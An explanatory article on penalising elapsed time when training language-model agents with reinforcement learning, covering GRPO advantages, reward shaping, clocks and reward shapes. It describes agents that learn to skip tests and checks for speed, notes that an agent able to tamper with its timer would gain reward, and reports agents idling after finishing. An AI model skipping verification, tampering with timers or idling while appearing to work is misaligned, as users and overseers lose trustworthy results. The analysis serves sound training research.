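# Penalising elapsed time when training language-model agents, and the risk of trading accuracy for speed

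## What a time term in the reward is, and why developers add one

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task over many steps, writing text and calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, until it submits a result. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a scoring rule turns the attempt into a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Most of the reward usually depends on whether the result was right. Some developers also include a time term, a part of the reward that depends on elapsed time, which is the number of seconds the agent spent generating text and waiting for tools.

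Developers penalise elapsed time because people have to wait for agents, and hardware costs money while they wait. But an agent also needs time to get things right, and the penalty for a second spent rerunning the tests is the same as for a second spent rereading a file for no reason.

### Rollouts, rewards and advantages

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task during training, from the prompt to the final answer, including every tool call. When it ends, the training software computes the reward, typically by adding up several parts. The model gets a task reward for a correct answer or a good result, a format reward for output in the required form, and a completion reward for finishing, or for finishing before a deadline. The format and completion rewards don't depend on whether the answer is correct. In a simple case, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero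 on an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally (*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*). The format reward was for putting the reasoning between designated tags.

A reward of 1 means little by itself, because on an easy task every attempt may earn it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind that model, therefore works by comparison. The model attempts the same task several times (16 times, in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero), and the algorithm converts each reward into a group-relative advantage:

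advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The update makes a rollout's text more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Older methods train a second network to estimate how good a rollout is, whereas GRPO compares each rollout with the rest of its group.

Suppose a model makes four rollouts of one task, with 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for the right form. Rollout A is correct and in form, so it earns 2. Rollouts B and C are wrong but in form, so they earn 1 each. Rollout D is wrong and out of form, so it earns 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, which gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. (As *OR Else* (2026) points out for GRPO in general, these figures depend on how the standard deviation is computed. Dividing by three instead of four shrinks the outer values to ±1.22.) B and C are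 wrong, but their rewards equal the group mean, so training on this group does not discourage them.

Each rollout is scored relative to its group, so a time penalty that is equal for all four rollouts has no effect. Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges small differences when nothing else separates the rollouts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that advantages grow on questions where nearly all attempts are right or nearly all are wrong, because the standard deviation there is small. If all four rollouts are correct and correctly formatted, their times alone determine which ones the update reinforces.

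Training of this kind follows the reward quite literally. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes a language agent that can call tools while the user is still speaking. One version of its reward gave little or no credit for these early calls. Correctness rose during training, but on one type of task the share of runs with an early call fell from 100% to 21%. After the developers restored the credit and retrained the agent, the share recovered to 61%. Overall correctness was 80% under both rewards. Early calls are a form of anticipation, so the finding is only suggestive about checks, which test a result already obtained. Still, most rewards give no direct credit for a check, so it can increase the task reward only by catching an error.

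### Why a reward for correctness lets time grow

With no time term in the reward, an agent loses nothing by taking longer, so its responses can become very long. Guo and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses lengthened steadily throughout training, while its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The longer responses contained verification, reflection and attempts at alternative approaches. When the team doubled the maximum length late in training, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), accuracy and length both jumped. This is decent evidence that much of the extra text helped, though the team did not remove the verification steps to measure their effect.

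Some of that length was still waste. Guo and colleagues concede that the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, still overthinks simple questions. The algorithm may also add length. *OR Else* credits the work on Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO, with identifying a bias in the optimisation that can favour longer responses. A developer with a slow agent therefore has reason to expect both useful work and padding in the same rollout.

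Agents can waste time in other ways too. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) adds a speed reward because equivalent runs can differ widely in duration when one calls its tools in sequence and the other in parallel. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) trains agents on the rate at which they earn reward, and reports that they reach good solutions sooner than with ordinary reinforcement learning. These agents write machine-learning scripts, and a script that crashes after two seconds is very quick. To keep the agent from being rewarded for failing fast, the method counts every failure as taking the full time limit and adds a penalty of −10.

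### Generation time and tool time

It would be simpler to charge for tokens, which a developer can count exactly. For a model that only reasons, this works tolerably well, because more text takes more time. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, explain why it breaks down once there are tools. Elapsed time is then a sum over the steps of the rollout, in which each step contributes its own generation time and its own tool time:

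elapsed time = sum over all steps of (generation time + tool time)

Two invented runs show how far tokens and seconds can part. Both use a model that generates 50 tokens a second.

| | Tokens | Generation time | Tool calls | Tool time | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short run, one slow tool | 500 | 10 s | 1 call of 290 s | 290 s | 300 s |
| Long run, fast tools | 5,000 | 100 s | 40 calls of 0.5 s | 20 s | 120 s |

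The run that uses ten times as many tokens finishes in less than half the time. It also makes more tool calls, so ranking the runs by either count puts them in the wrong order. A token penalty would fall most heavily on the faster run and would barely shorten the slower one, where halving the text saves only 5 of 300 seconds.

Penalising elapsed time pushes the agent hardest to cut its slowest steps, which is risky when those steps check its work. If the slow tool in the short run is the project's full test suite, the agent can save the most time by submitting its code without running the tests.

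How much time a habit wastes also depends on how quickly the agent's tools respond. Ma and colleagues had models of several sizes play text adventure games under a time limit and varied the delay on each tool call. In the game *Detective*, with no delay and limits of 50 to 120 seconds, a model with 8 billion parameters beat models with 14 and 32 billion because it fitted more moves into the same time. With delays of about 50 seconds, every model made roughly the same number of moves, and the largest was consistently best. The experiment compares models and involves no time term in training, but it shows that whether quick, frequent action is a good use of time can depend on tool delays, which the agent cannot know in advance.

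### Time charges, deadlines and utilisation bonuses

"Rewarding the agent for its use of time" can mean three different things. A time penalty lowers the reward with every second used. A deadline removes some or all of the reward if the agent exceeds a time limit, but time used before the limit has no effect. A utilisation bonus increases the reward as the agent uses more of its allowed time.

Leaving aside any effect on correctness, extra time spent on a task can lower the reward, leave it unchanged or raise it, depending on the kind of time term the developer chooses. For example, an agent with a 100-second limit might have an answer after 40 seconds and be able to spend another 40 checking it. With a penalty of 0.001 per second, checking lowers the reward by 0.04. With only a deadline, checking doesn't change the reward, because the agent still finishes at 80 seconds. With a utilisation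 bonus that rises evenly from 0 to 0.1 over the 100 seconds, checking raises the reward by 0.04.

A utilisation bonus rewards the agent for using its time, but on its own it rewards idle time as much as careful work. Results for one kind of time term do not carry over to another. Timely-RL, the training method of Ma and colleagues, combines a deadline with a utilisation bonus and has no per-second penalty, so it is weak evidence about how such a penalty would affect an agent.

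A time penalty rewards skipping work more directly than other kinds of penalty do. Suppose the four rollouts above took 300 seconds (A), 50 (B), 250 (C) and 200 (D). With a penalty of 0.001 per second, their rewards become 1.70, 0.95, 0.75 and −0.20, and their advantages +1.33, +0.22, −0.07 and −1.48. A, the correct rollout, still has by far the highest advantage. But the advantage of B, a quick wrong answer, has risen from 0 to +0.22, so the update now makes B more likely.

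### Why a charge on time changes which behaviour is best

Adding rewards to guide an agent's training is an old practice known as reward shaping. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, recalls an early problem with it. Experimenters gave a positive reward in one area of a task without penalising the agent for leaving, so the agent could earn more reward by repeatedly leaving and returning.

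Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Their answer concerns the agent's policy, its rule for choosing what to do in each situation. The developer assigns a number Φ, called the potential, to every state the task can be in. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is a weight of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Shaping of this form, called potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from rescaling the reward, any other addition may make a worse policy come out on top, unless the developer knows more about the task.

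The reason is that the potentials cancel. With γ at 1, each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so over a whole rollout only the last state's potential minus the first's remains. The agent's actions can't change the first state, but they can change the last, and Grześ shows that this can lead the agent to learn the wrong behaviour. If an ending worth 100 has a potential of 10 and a worthless ending has a potential of 1,000, the shaped rewards are 110 and 1,000, so the agent learns to prefer the worthless ending. His remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever a rollout stops. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the condition slightly more generally, requiring that the remainder at the end not depend on the agent's actions, and setting it to zero is the standard way to ensure that.

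A per-second penalty fits this pattern until the last step. The potential can be −0.001 times the elapsed seconds because, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts, Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee in 2012 to potentials that depend on time. In a rollout of three 100-second steps, the first two steps each reduce the reward by 0.1. The third ends the rollout, so the potential returns from −0.2 to zero and the agent gets 0.2 back, which brings the total penalty to zero. The penalty therefore preserves the best policy only if the developer gives it back at the end of the episode. Under GRPO with one total reward per rollout, giving it back would leave the advantages unchanged, so the penalty would not make the agent faster.

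Developers who want speed therefore keep the time penalty and give up the guarantee, because they want the quicker of two routes to the same answer to win. But the penalty also applies to checks. Suppose a check takes 60 seconds and raises the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 85%. With a task reward of 1, the check adds 0.05 to the expected reward, but a penalty of 0.001 per second subtracts 0.06, so the best policy skips the check. An agent that learns to skip it is following the reward as written, not exploiting a loophole or showing a fault in training. If the penalty were halved, it would subtract only 0.03, and the best policy would keep the check. Both outcomes are consistent with the theorem, which shows only that keeping the penalty *may* change the best policy. The theorem also doesn't show how close a real training run comes to the best policy.

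Suppose a team adds a time penalty and its agent's average run time falls from 300 seconds to 180. The agent may have started calling its tools in parallel and stopped rereading files, or it may have stopped running the tests. Anyone who relies on the agent needs to know whether it cut waste or work that made its answers right, and they can't tell from the average alone.

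## Measuring elapsed time and finding the time pressure already in training

An agent's average run time can fall from 300 seconds to 180 without any change in the agent, for example because the team moved it to faster chips or took the second measurement at night, when fewer jobs shared the servers. Run times can also fall during training even without a time penalty, because some common ways of running reinforcement learning favour quick rollouts. A developer who wants to add a time penalty therefore has to choose how to measure time, and then find out how strongly the training already pushes the agent towards speed.

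### Choosing a clock

The obvious choice is measured wall-clock time, the seconds between the agent receiving the task and finishing it. This is how long users wait, and it includes everything that slows an agent down. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured it with a timer outside the sandbox, the agent's sealed-off environment. Agents could look up the time inside the sandbox but couldn't change the recorded run time. The same precaution makes sense in training, because an agent that could tamper with its timer would earn more reward by doing so.

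Wall-clock time also depends on things the agent doesn't control. Suppose four rollouts of a task are all correct and do the same work, but three take 100 seconds and the fourth takes 130 because its server was busy. With a penalty of 0.001 per second, the rewards differ by only 0.03, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +0.58 for the three faster rollouts and −1.73 for the fourth. The update then discourages the fourth rollout for a delay it didn't cause. A smaller penalty wouldn't help, because the standard deviation would shrink in proportion and leave the advantages the same.

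Differences in serving can be large. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko repeated 35 question-answering runs of one agent, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, changing only the provider. The typical factor by which the agent missed its requested run time went from 3.78 to 2.95, though some of that may be ordinary variation between runs. Hardware can also change which of two rollouts is quicker, because some chips are better at reading long prompts and others at writing text. A developer can reduce the noise by running a whole group of rollouts at the same time on the same kind of machine, and by logging the wait for a free processor separately.

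A simulated clock removes the noise. *Interoception*, Singh's Stanford course project on training a model to work within a time budget, calculates time from the text the model produces, so the same text always takes the same time. The simulator assumes an Nvidia A100 processor and counts about 35 milliseconds per token, so a 128-token chunk takes about 4.5 seconds. It adds the time to read the prompt only on the first turn, because it assumes the server stores what it has already read. The developer can also simulate a different processor without owning one.

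Singh acknowledges that the simulator leaves out hardware contention and batching, in which a server handles several requests together. His task also involves no outside tools. For an agent with tools, the developer would also need a duration for every tool call, perhaps taken from recordings of real runs. If the simulator assigns 20 seconds to a test suite that really takes 290, the agent will learn habits suited to a much faster test suite than the one it will use.

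Counting steps is simpler still, and neither load nor hardware affects the count. But a step can take half a second or five minutes, so a penalty per step can favour the slower of two runs, as it would with the invented runs in the previous section. Step counts are a reasonable substitute for elapsed time only where most steps take about the same time.

A developer can also divide the measured time by the time of a reference run on the same task, which puts short and long tasks on one scale. With a penalty of 0.001 per second, a 10% saving is worth 0.003 on a 30-second task and 0.18 on a 30-minute task. If the penalty applies to the ratio instead, the saving is worth the same on both. Dividing also cancels differences in load and hardware, but only if the reference run faced the same conditions. A reference time measured on an idle cluster doesn't correct for a busy one. Dividing also can't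 correct for a delay to one rollout in a group, because all the rollouts share one reference time, so the delayed fourth rollout still looks slow.

Parallel tool calls complicate the choice further. Three searches that take 10, 12 and 20 seconds take 42 seconds in sequence but only 20 in parallel. Measured time reflects this saving. A simulator that adds up all tool times would record 42 seconds either way and give the agent no reason to work in parallel, so the simulator has to count only the longest call in each step.

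| Clock | Server load | Hardware differences | Parallel tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured seconds | Adds noise to the reward | The same behaviour earns different rewards on different machines | Reflects the real saving |
| Simulated seconds | No effect | No effect, because the developer fixes the hardware | Reflects the saving if the simulator uses the longest call in each step |
| Counted steps | No effect | No effect | Reflects the saving if the count is of the model's turns, but not if it is of tool calls |
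| Time relative to a reference run | Cancels if the reference run faced the same load | Cancels if the reference run used the same hardware | Reflects the real saving |

Whatever clock the reward uses, the developer should log measured seconds as well, since those are what the time term is supposed to reduce.

### MiniMax-M2's speed reward

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes a reward based on relative time, which the company MiniMax used in training a family of large agent models:

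speed reward = h(completion time / baseline time)

Completion time is the rollout's wall-clock time, baseline time is a reference, and h is a function that decreases as the ratio grows. The reward at each step of the rollout is a weighted sum:

reward = α × process reward + β × speed reward + performance reward

The process reward covers how the agent works, with penalties for mixing languages and for malformed tool calls, and the performance reward covers the result. MiniMax added the speed reward to encourage the agent to find work it can do in parallel.

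The ratio doesn't distinguish time saved by running steps in parallel from time saved by skipping them. Suppose the baseline is 120 seconds and the agent also takes 120 seconds, including three 20-second searches run one after another. If it runs the searches in parallel, it finishes in 80 seconds and the ratio falls from 1 to 0.67. If it instead skips a 40-second test run, it also finishes in 80 seconds and earns the same speed reward. The performance reward differs between the two cases only when skipping the tests lets an error through.

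How serious this is depends on details that the technical report omits. It gives no form for h, no value for β and no definition of the baseline run. It also has no ablation comparing the results with those of training without the speed reward. The baseline might be an earlier model's time, a target set by hand or the average of the current group. Unlike an earlier model's time, a group average would keep getting shorter as the agent got faster.

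The formula is also unclear about how often the agent receives the speed reward. As printed, it adds the reward at every step, even though nobody knows the completion time until the rollout ends. An agent would then receive the reward 40 times in a 40-step rollout, and if h is positive, it could earn more by taking more steps. MiniMax presumably handles this sensibly, but anyone copying the formula would have to work out how.

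On SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, MiniMax reports an average of 31.3 minutes per task for its M2.1 model and 22.8 minutes for its successor, M2.5, a 27% cut in time. On the model card, MiniMax describes M2.5 as 37% faster, which is the corresponding increase in speed. Tokens per task fell by only 5%, from 3.72 million to 3.52 million.

More parallel tool use would explain a large saving in time with a small saving in tokens. MiniMax attributes the speedup to parallel tool calling, better task decomposition and fast serving, at 100 tokens a second. The comparison is between two different models, so it can't show how much the speed reward contributed.

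The token counts would have been a poor guide to elapsed time anyway. At 100 tokens a second, a model can write about 137,000 tokens in 22.8 minutes, so nearly all of the 3.52 million must be text that M2.5 read, probably the task history, which an agent rereads at each step.

### When fast rollouts reach the optimiser first

An agent can become faster even when nothing in the reward depends on time. One cause is asynchronous training, in which many copies of the agent work at once and the optimiser, the software that updates the model, uses rollouts as they finish. Developers train this way because waiting for every rollout would leave expensive hardware idle, but it means the optimiser uses quick rollouts before slow ones.

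In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) saw the effect in Qwen2.5-3B, a small model they trained to write machine-learning programs for 12 tasks from the competition site Kaggle. A working program's reward was its score on held-out data and did not depend on run time. One task was to predict which online requests for a free pizza would succeed. The programs' average run time dropped steeply during training, and the agent settled on logistic regression, a simple method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, while a slower method, the random forest, scored 0.65.

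Yang and colleagues explain the drift by counting samples. If the agent chooses action x with probability π(x), and x takes Δt(x) seconds, then over T seconds of training the optimiser receives about this many samples of x:

π(x) × T / Δt(x)

Suppose the agent writes two kinds of program equally often, one that runs for 10 seconds and one that runs for 100. In 1,000 seconds the optimiser receives about 50 samples of the fast kind and 5 of the slow kind. If each fast program has an advantage of +1 and each slow one +3, the advantages add up to 50 for the fast kind and 15 for the slow kind, so training favours the fast kind even though the slow kind is better.

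Their remedy, the duration-aware update, multiplies each sample's contribution by the time it took. The totals become 500 and 1,500, which restores the 1:3 ratio of the advantages. In practice, they divide each duration by the batch average to avoid very large updates. The weighting also pushes a slow program with a negative advantage down harder, so it isn't a bonus for slowness.

With duration-aware updates, the agent found slower but better methods, such as gradient boosting, and its best solutions improved by a modest 3.85% on average over the ordinary algorithm. When Yang and colleagues separately tested partial credit for programs that got only part of the way, the best solutions improved by 22.06%. Average run times kept falling during training even with the duration-aware updates. Yang and colleagues attribute this to good programs generally being fast, which would make much of the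 fall harmless. They also note that slow actions often time out, and weighting cannot recover the score of a program that never finished.

The formula may overstate the problem for some set-ups. A worker that finishes each program before starting the next will, in the long run, complete fast and slow programs in the same proportions in which the model writes them. Slow samples become underrepresented when the optimiser updates the model before they finish. The algorithm of Yang and colleagues starts more programs than it needs and updates the model as soon as a full batch has finished. If it started 256 programs, kept the first 128 to finish, and at least 128 were fast, the batch would contain no slow programs. Multiplying by duration can correct an undercount of slow programs, but it can't correct for their complete absence from a batch.

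Leaving out slow rollouts also changes the group mean under GRPO. If the trainer calculates the mean from the first 12 of 16 rollouts to finish, it compares quick rollouts only with each other, and the four slowest, which may include the most careful, have no influence on the update.

### MiniMax's windowed queue

MiniMax's *Forge* (2026), a post on the company's training system, describes asynchronous scheduling as part of how the company handles the conflict between processing many rollouts quickly and keeping training stable. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports that rollouts take anything from seconds to hours. If the optimiser takes whichever finish first, short and easy tasks dominate the early batches and hard ones cluster in the later ones, which destabilises training. If it takes them strictly in first-in, first-out order, a single slow rollout holds up everything behind it.

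The compromise is a windowed queue, in which the optimiser may take only finished rollouts within a window at the front. MiniMax sets the window at 30% of the queue's length, so in a queue of 1,000 rollouts, the optimiser can choose any finished rollout among the first 300. Rollout 301 has to wait, even if it has finished, until the optimiser has used rollout 1. Fast rollouts can therefore get only a limited distance ahead, and slow ones are still used eventually. MiniMax reports that this keeps the mix of tasks close to what strict order would give and substantially reduces idle time, though it gives no figures for either.

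Combining this queue with duration-aware updates would probably be a mistake. If the optimiser uses every rollout exactly once, slow rollouts are no longer underrepresented, and multiplying by duration would give them too much weight.

### Timeouts, length caps and discounting

Most training set-ups limit the time, steps or tokens of a rollout, if only to stop an agent that is stuck. If a rollout that hits the limit counts as a failure, the limit acts as a deadline, even if the developer doesn't think of it as a time penalty. Suppose a careful method is right in 90% of the rollouts it finishes, but 30% of its rollouts run past the limit. It succeeds in only 63% of all rollouts, so training will favour a hastier method that always finishes and is right in 70%.

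Length caps have the same effect. Guo and colleagues saw accuracy jump when they doubled DeepSeek-R1-Zero's maximum length, which suggests the old cap had been cutting off useful work.

Limits can also make results misleading. Singh switched off an optional hard time limit because it would have cut long rollouts short whenever the budget was small. Run times would then have followed the budget, and the model would have seemed to be pacing itself when the software was stopping it. Singh kept the caps on turns and text, and a rollout that reached one without submitting an answer received no reward for correctness.

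Ofengenden and Andriushchenko set a hidden cut-off at twice the longest time they requested for a task. They recorded the 41 runs that reached it separately from runs the agents ended themselves. Training logs should also separate the two, because a falling average can come from either.

Discounting is a less visible source of pressure. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 for a correct answer is worth about 0.9 at the start if the answer is 10 steps away and about 0.6 if it is 50 steps away. The discount depends on the number of steps, not their duration, so running a five-minute test suite in one step reduces the discounted reward less than reading five files in five steps of half a second each.

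Yang and colleagues point out that earlier work on agents mostly relied on discounting and ignored differences in how long turns take. They set the discount factor γ to 1 in their own training, which removes the time pressure that discounting creates. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* includes a discount factor in one formula but gives no value for it.

A developer can estimate this background pressure by training the agent once with the time term switched off. The useful measurements are elapsed time, the share of rollouts that hit a limit, and the durations of the rollouts the optimiser used compared with those of all rollouts started. If rollout times fall from 300 seconds to 200 without the time term and from 300 to 180 with it, the time term accounts for about 20 seconds of the 120-second reduction. Training runs vary, so confirming a difference that small would take several runs of each kind.

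### What the agent needs to know about time

A language model has no internal clock and can only infer the time from its context. How much this matters depends on how training penalises time. With a per-second penalty, an agent can learn habits that generally save time, such as calling tools in parallel, without seeing a clock. But it may not notice when a search engine that usually answers in one second takes 50. Meeting a deadline is even harder if the agent doesn't know the limit or how much time is left.

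The developer can supply the time in messages. Singh's software sent the model a message with the elapsed time after every 128 tokens. A fuller version added the total budget, the time remaining and an instruction to answer when time had nearly run out. With this version, even the untrained model adjusted its answering time to the budget. Ma and colleagues' method, Timely-RL, instead gives the agent a timer tool to consult.

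A timer tool is useful only if the agent checks it in time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave Fable 5.1 a chemistry question and asked it to work for 75 seconds. It thought for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, planned to pace itself within the 75 seconds, and answered after 15 minutes. Messages giving the elapsed time after each step are harder to miss, but they can't arrive during a long stretch of thinking or a slow tool call. Singh avoided long gaps by breaking the model's reasoning into short chunks.

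An agent may know the time even when it isn't told. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found time cues, such as timestamps in logs and durations of tool calls, in every transcript they examined. They also cite a public investigation of agents that used an external signal to work out when their runs would end. Those agents are believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs.

### How well current agents manage their time

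AgentTime has 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, covering question answering, coding, computer use and automated research. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work on each task for the full stated time and do it as well as they could. Each agent received every task at three requested durations, usually each four times the previous one. Across the benchmark, the requested durations ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. In separate experiments, agents forecast how long a task would take them, or estimated afterwards how long it had taken.

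The main experiments tested Fable 5.1 and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Each ran in its developer's own harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. In the table, a "typical miss" is the average factor by which a time was wrong in either direction, so 1 would be perfect and 2 means a time was typically double or half the correct value.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
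|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical miss when following a requested time | 2.86 | 1.77 | 1.18 |
| Increase in run time when the request was 16 times longer | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |
| Typical miss when forecasting run time | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Typical miss when estimating afterwards, without time cues | about 2.6 | 5.38 | about 2.6 |

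Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the requested time. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the harnesses of Fable and Astra on a subset of tasks, most of the gap between the two remained, so the gap comes mainly from the models, not the harnesses.

Astra was good at working for a stated length of time but not at predicting how long it would need. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three models, but the median run time was 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Under a deadline, an agent that expects a check to take three times as long as it does may skip it even though there is time.

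Estimates made afterwards depended heavily on time cues. On a set of 23 tasks, a tool that reported elapsed time made them almost exact. Sol was also very accurate with its ordinary transcript, but its typical miss rose from 1.07 to 5.38 when the researchers removed timestamps and other cues. Most of the error for Sol and Astra came from short question-answering runs. An agent that learns to manage its time using timestamps in training may therefore do much worse in a product whose logs have none.

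Finishing on time was also a poor sign that an agent had been working throughout. In 158 Astra runs with transcripts clear enough to classify, 14 agents explicitly slept after they appeared to have finished, and 74 went back over earlier work. When asked to spend 75 seconds on one question, Fable settled on an answer after about 20 seconds and spent the rest of the time repeatedly checking the clock.

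More time usually did not improve the result. For nearly two thirds of tasks, the score was the same at the longest requested time as at the shortest, and it rose for only about a quarter. Some gains were large, though. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to spend 15 minutes and 100% when asked to spend an hour.

These agents were told to fill the time, so their sleeping is weak evidence of how they would behave under a time penalty. It is more of a warning about utilisation bonuses, which reward the same idle seconds. Each agent also ran each task only once per requested duration, with a single wording of the instruction. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suspect that agents can learn to follow a requested duration through reinforcement learning, but they trained no models to test this.

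### One time budget for each group

A developer who trains an agent with stated time budgets will usually want to vary them so that the agent learns to handle both short and long ones. Under GRPO, the budget should vary between groups but not within them. Singh drew a budget of between 1 and 40 seconds for each problem and gave it to all 16 rollouts.

Giving rollouts in the same group different time budgets distorts their advantages, because GRPO treats the group mean as a measure of how hard the task was. Suppose an agent always solves a task correctly in 60 seconds, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer before the deadline and 0 otherwise. If two rollouts get 100 seconds and two get 10, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The first two rollouts did nothing unusual, and if the task can't be solved in 10 seconds, the other two could not have earned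 the reward. With one budget for all four, the rewards would be equal and the advantages zero, which is correct because the agent has nothing to learn from these rollouts.

Singh warns that mixed budgets would "poison the advantage estimate", but didn't run an experiment to compare mixed and shared budgets. The damage may be milder, since errors in opposite directions tend to cancel over many groups. The main effect is probably noise and slower learning. Giving every rollout in a group the same budget has no downside, though, and the same reasoning applies to anything else outside the agent's control that slows a rollout. For example, if a developer varies the delay of a simulated search engine during training, every rollout in a group should get the same delay.

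A shared budget also means that each group compares only different ways of using the same amount of time. To learn to treat a 10-second budget differently from a 10-minute one, the agent has to train on both across many groups. If every training task had a 60-second limit, we would have little reason to expect the agent to behave sensibly when a user allows it an hour.

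## Choosing the shape of the time term

When an agent has a stated time budget, its reward can depend on how the elapsed time t compares with the limit T. The shape of the time term is the formula for this dependence. The slope, which can change during a rollout, is what the agent gains or loses by working one second longer. The formulas below omit the weight by which the developer multiplies the time term before adding it to the reward.

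### Shapes that reward stopping sooner

The simplest shape is a linear charge, the per-second penalty of the earlier examples:

time term = −t / T

The time term has a slope of −1/T throughout, where T is the time limit. With a limit of 100 seconds and a weight of 0.1, each second lowers the reward by 0.001, so the agent gains by stopping sooner unless the extra time would improve accuracy enough to offset the penalty. *Learning When to Think While Listening in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), a paper on training models to reason about speech, warns that optimising latency alone can produce premature answers and empty thoughts.

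Some developers write the charge as a bonus. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) trains search agents with a bonus equal to the share of the budget they have left, which in seconds would be 1 − t/T. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so if every rollout received this bonus, it would have exactly the same effect as the charge. (The method gives it only for correct answers, which does change the effect.)

Dividing by T makes the penalty for the same delay larger when the limit is tight. Ten extra seconds add 0.1 to the penalty with a limit of 100 seconds and 0.01 with a limit of 1,000. *CARE-PO* (2026) similarly divides the number of tool calls by an estimate of how many the task needs, which makes the penalty per call smaller on tasks that need more calls. One more call adds a third to the penalty on a three-call task but only a tenth on a ten-call task.

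A ramp leaves short rollouts alone. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, train game-playing and web-shopping agents with a penalty that starts at half the maximum response length. They count tokens, but the same formula works for seconds:

time term = 0 if t is below T/2
time term = −(t − T/2) / (T/2) from T/2 to T
time term = −1 from T onwards

The slope is zero in the first half and −2/T in the second. A check that ends within 50 seconds adds no penalty, while each second of checking in the second half adds twice the penalty it would under a linear term of the same weight. Past the limit the slope is zero again, so an agent that has used 101 seconds gets no further penalty for taking 300. This matters little for a response that can't exceed its maximum length, but an agent waiting for a slow tool can run far past the limit.

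Discounting also favours speed, though it counts steps. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, divide each rollout at milestones, such as picking up the right object in a simulated household. Their method, BEACON, gives each action credit according to how soon the next milestone followed:

credit = milestone reward × 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of steps from the action to the milestone

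Each further step removes 5% of the remaining credit. Actions after the last completed milestone get no credit of this kind. The credit is mainly meant to reward partial progress in rollouts that eventually fail, but the discount also encourages the agent to reach milestones in fewer steps.

Adding up the credits from this formula would favour slower routes. With a milestone reward of 1, a five-step route earns 4.5 in total and a 20-step route earns 12.8. BEACON avoids this problem by comparing each action's credit with the group's average credit per step, which is 0.77 for a group of just these two routes. Training therefore discourages the first action of the slow route, which gets 0.38, and encourages the last action of either route, which gets 1. As a result, a check made early in a long stretch loses most of its credit, however useful it was, while the same check just before a milestone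 keeps nearly all of it.

### Shapes that leave time within the limit free

A hard deadline has no slope at all, only a drop:

time term = 1 if t is at most T, and 0 otherwise

The hyperbolic term replaces the drop with a gradual decline:

time term = min(1, T/t)

The time term in Singh's first reward stays at 1 up to the time limit T, then falls as T/t, where t is the elapsed time. Its slope after the limit is −T/t², so the later the agent is, the less it gains from each second it saves. With a 100-second limit, the slope is −0.01 per second just after the limit and −0.0025 per second at 200 seconds.

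Under both shapes, only the task reward determines whether a check within the limit is worthwhile. An agent can still learn to pace itself if the stated limit varies. *Engagement Process* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems with budgets of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer within the budget and 0 otherwise. It wrote the shortest solutions of the models compared when budgets were tight, and longer ones when budgets were larger. Models trained only for correctness did not reliably adapt to the budget, even when training capped their output at 8,000 tokens. This evidence concerns tokens, which a model controls much more directly than seconds.

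### Shapes that penalise early answers

Timely-RL's utilisation bonus follows the first quarter of a sine wave:

time term = sin(πt / 2T), up to the limit

The bonus rises with time up to the limit, but its slope shrinks towards zero. With a limit of 100 seconds, one more second adds 0.016 at the start, 0.011 at the halfway point and 0.002 at 90 seconds. The bonus therefore discourages very short rollouts most strongly. After the limit, the bonus stays at its maximum, but Timely-RL gives no reward at all, even for a correct answer.

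Singh later replaced the hyperbolic term with a window, a bell-shaped curve that peaks at the limit:

time term = exp(−((t − T) / (σT))²)

The width σ is set separately for early and late answers. Singh kept the late width at 0.10 and tried early widths of 0.25, 0.17 and 0.10. With these widths, an answer 10% early gets 0.85, 0.71 and 0.37 respectively. The change removed the flat stretch inside the budget to give the agent a reason to aim for T, but it did not produce a model that was both accurate and well paced.

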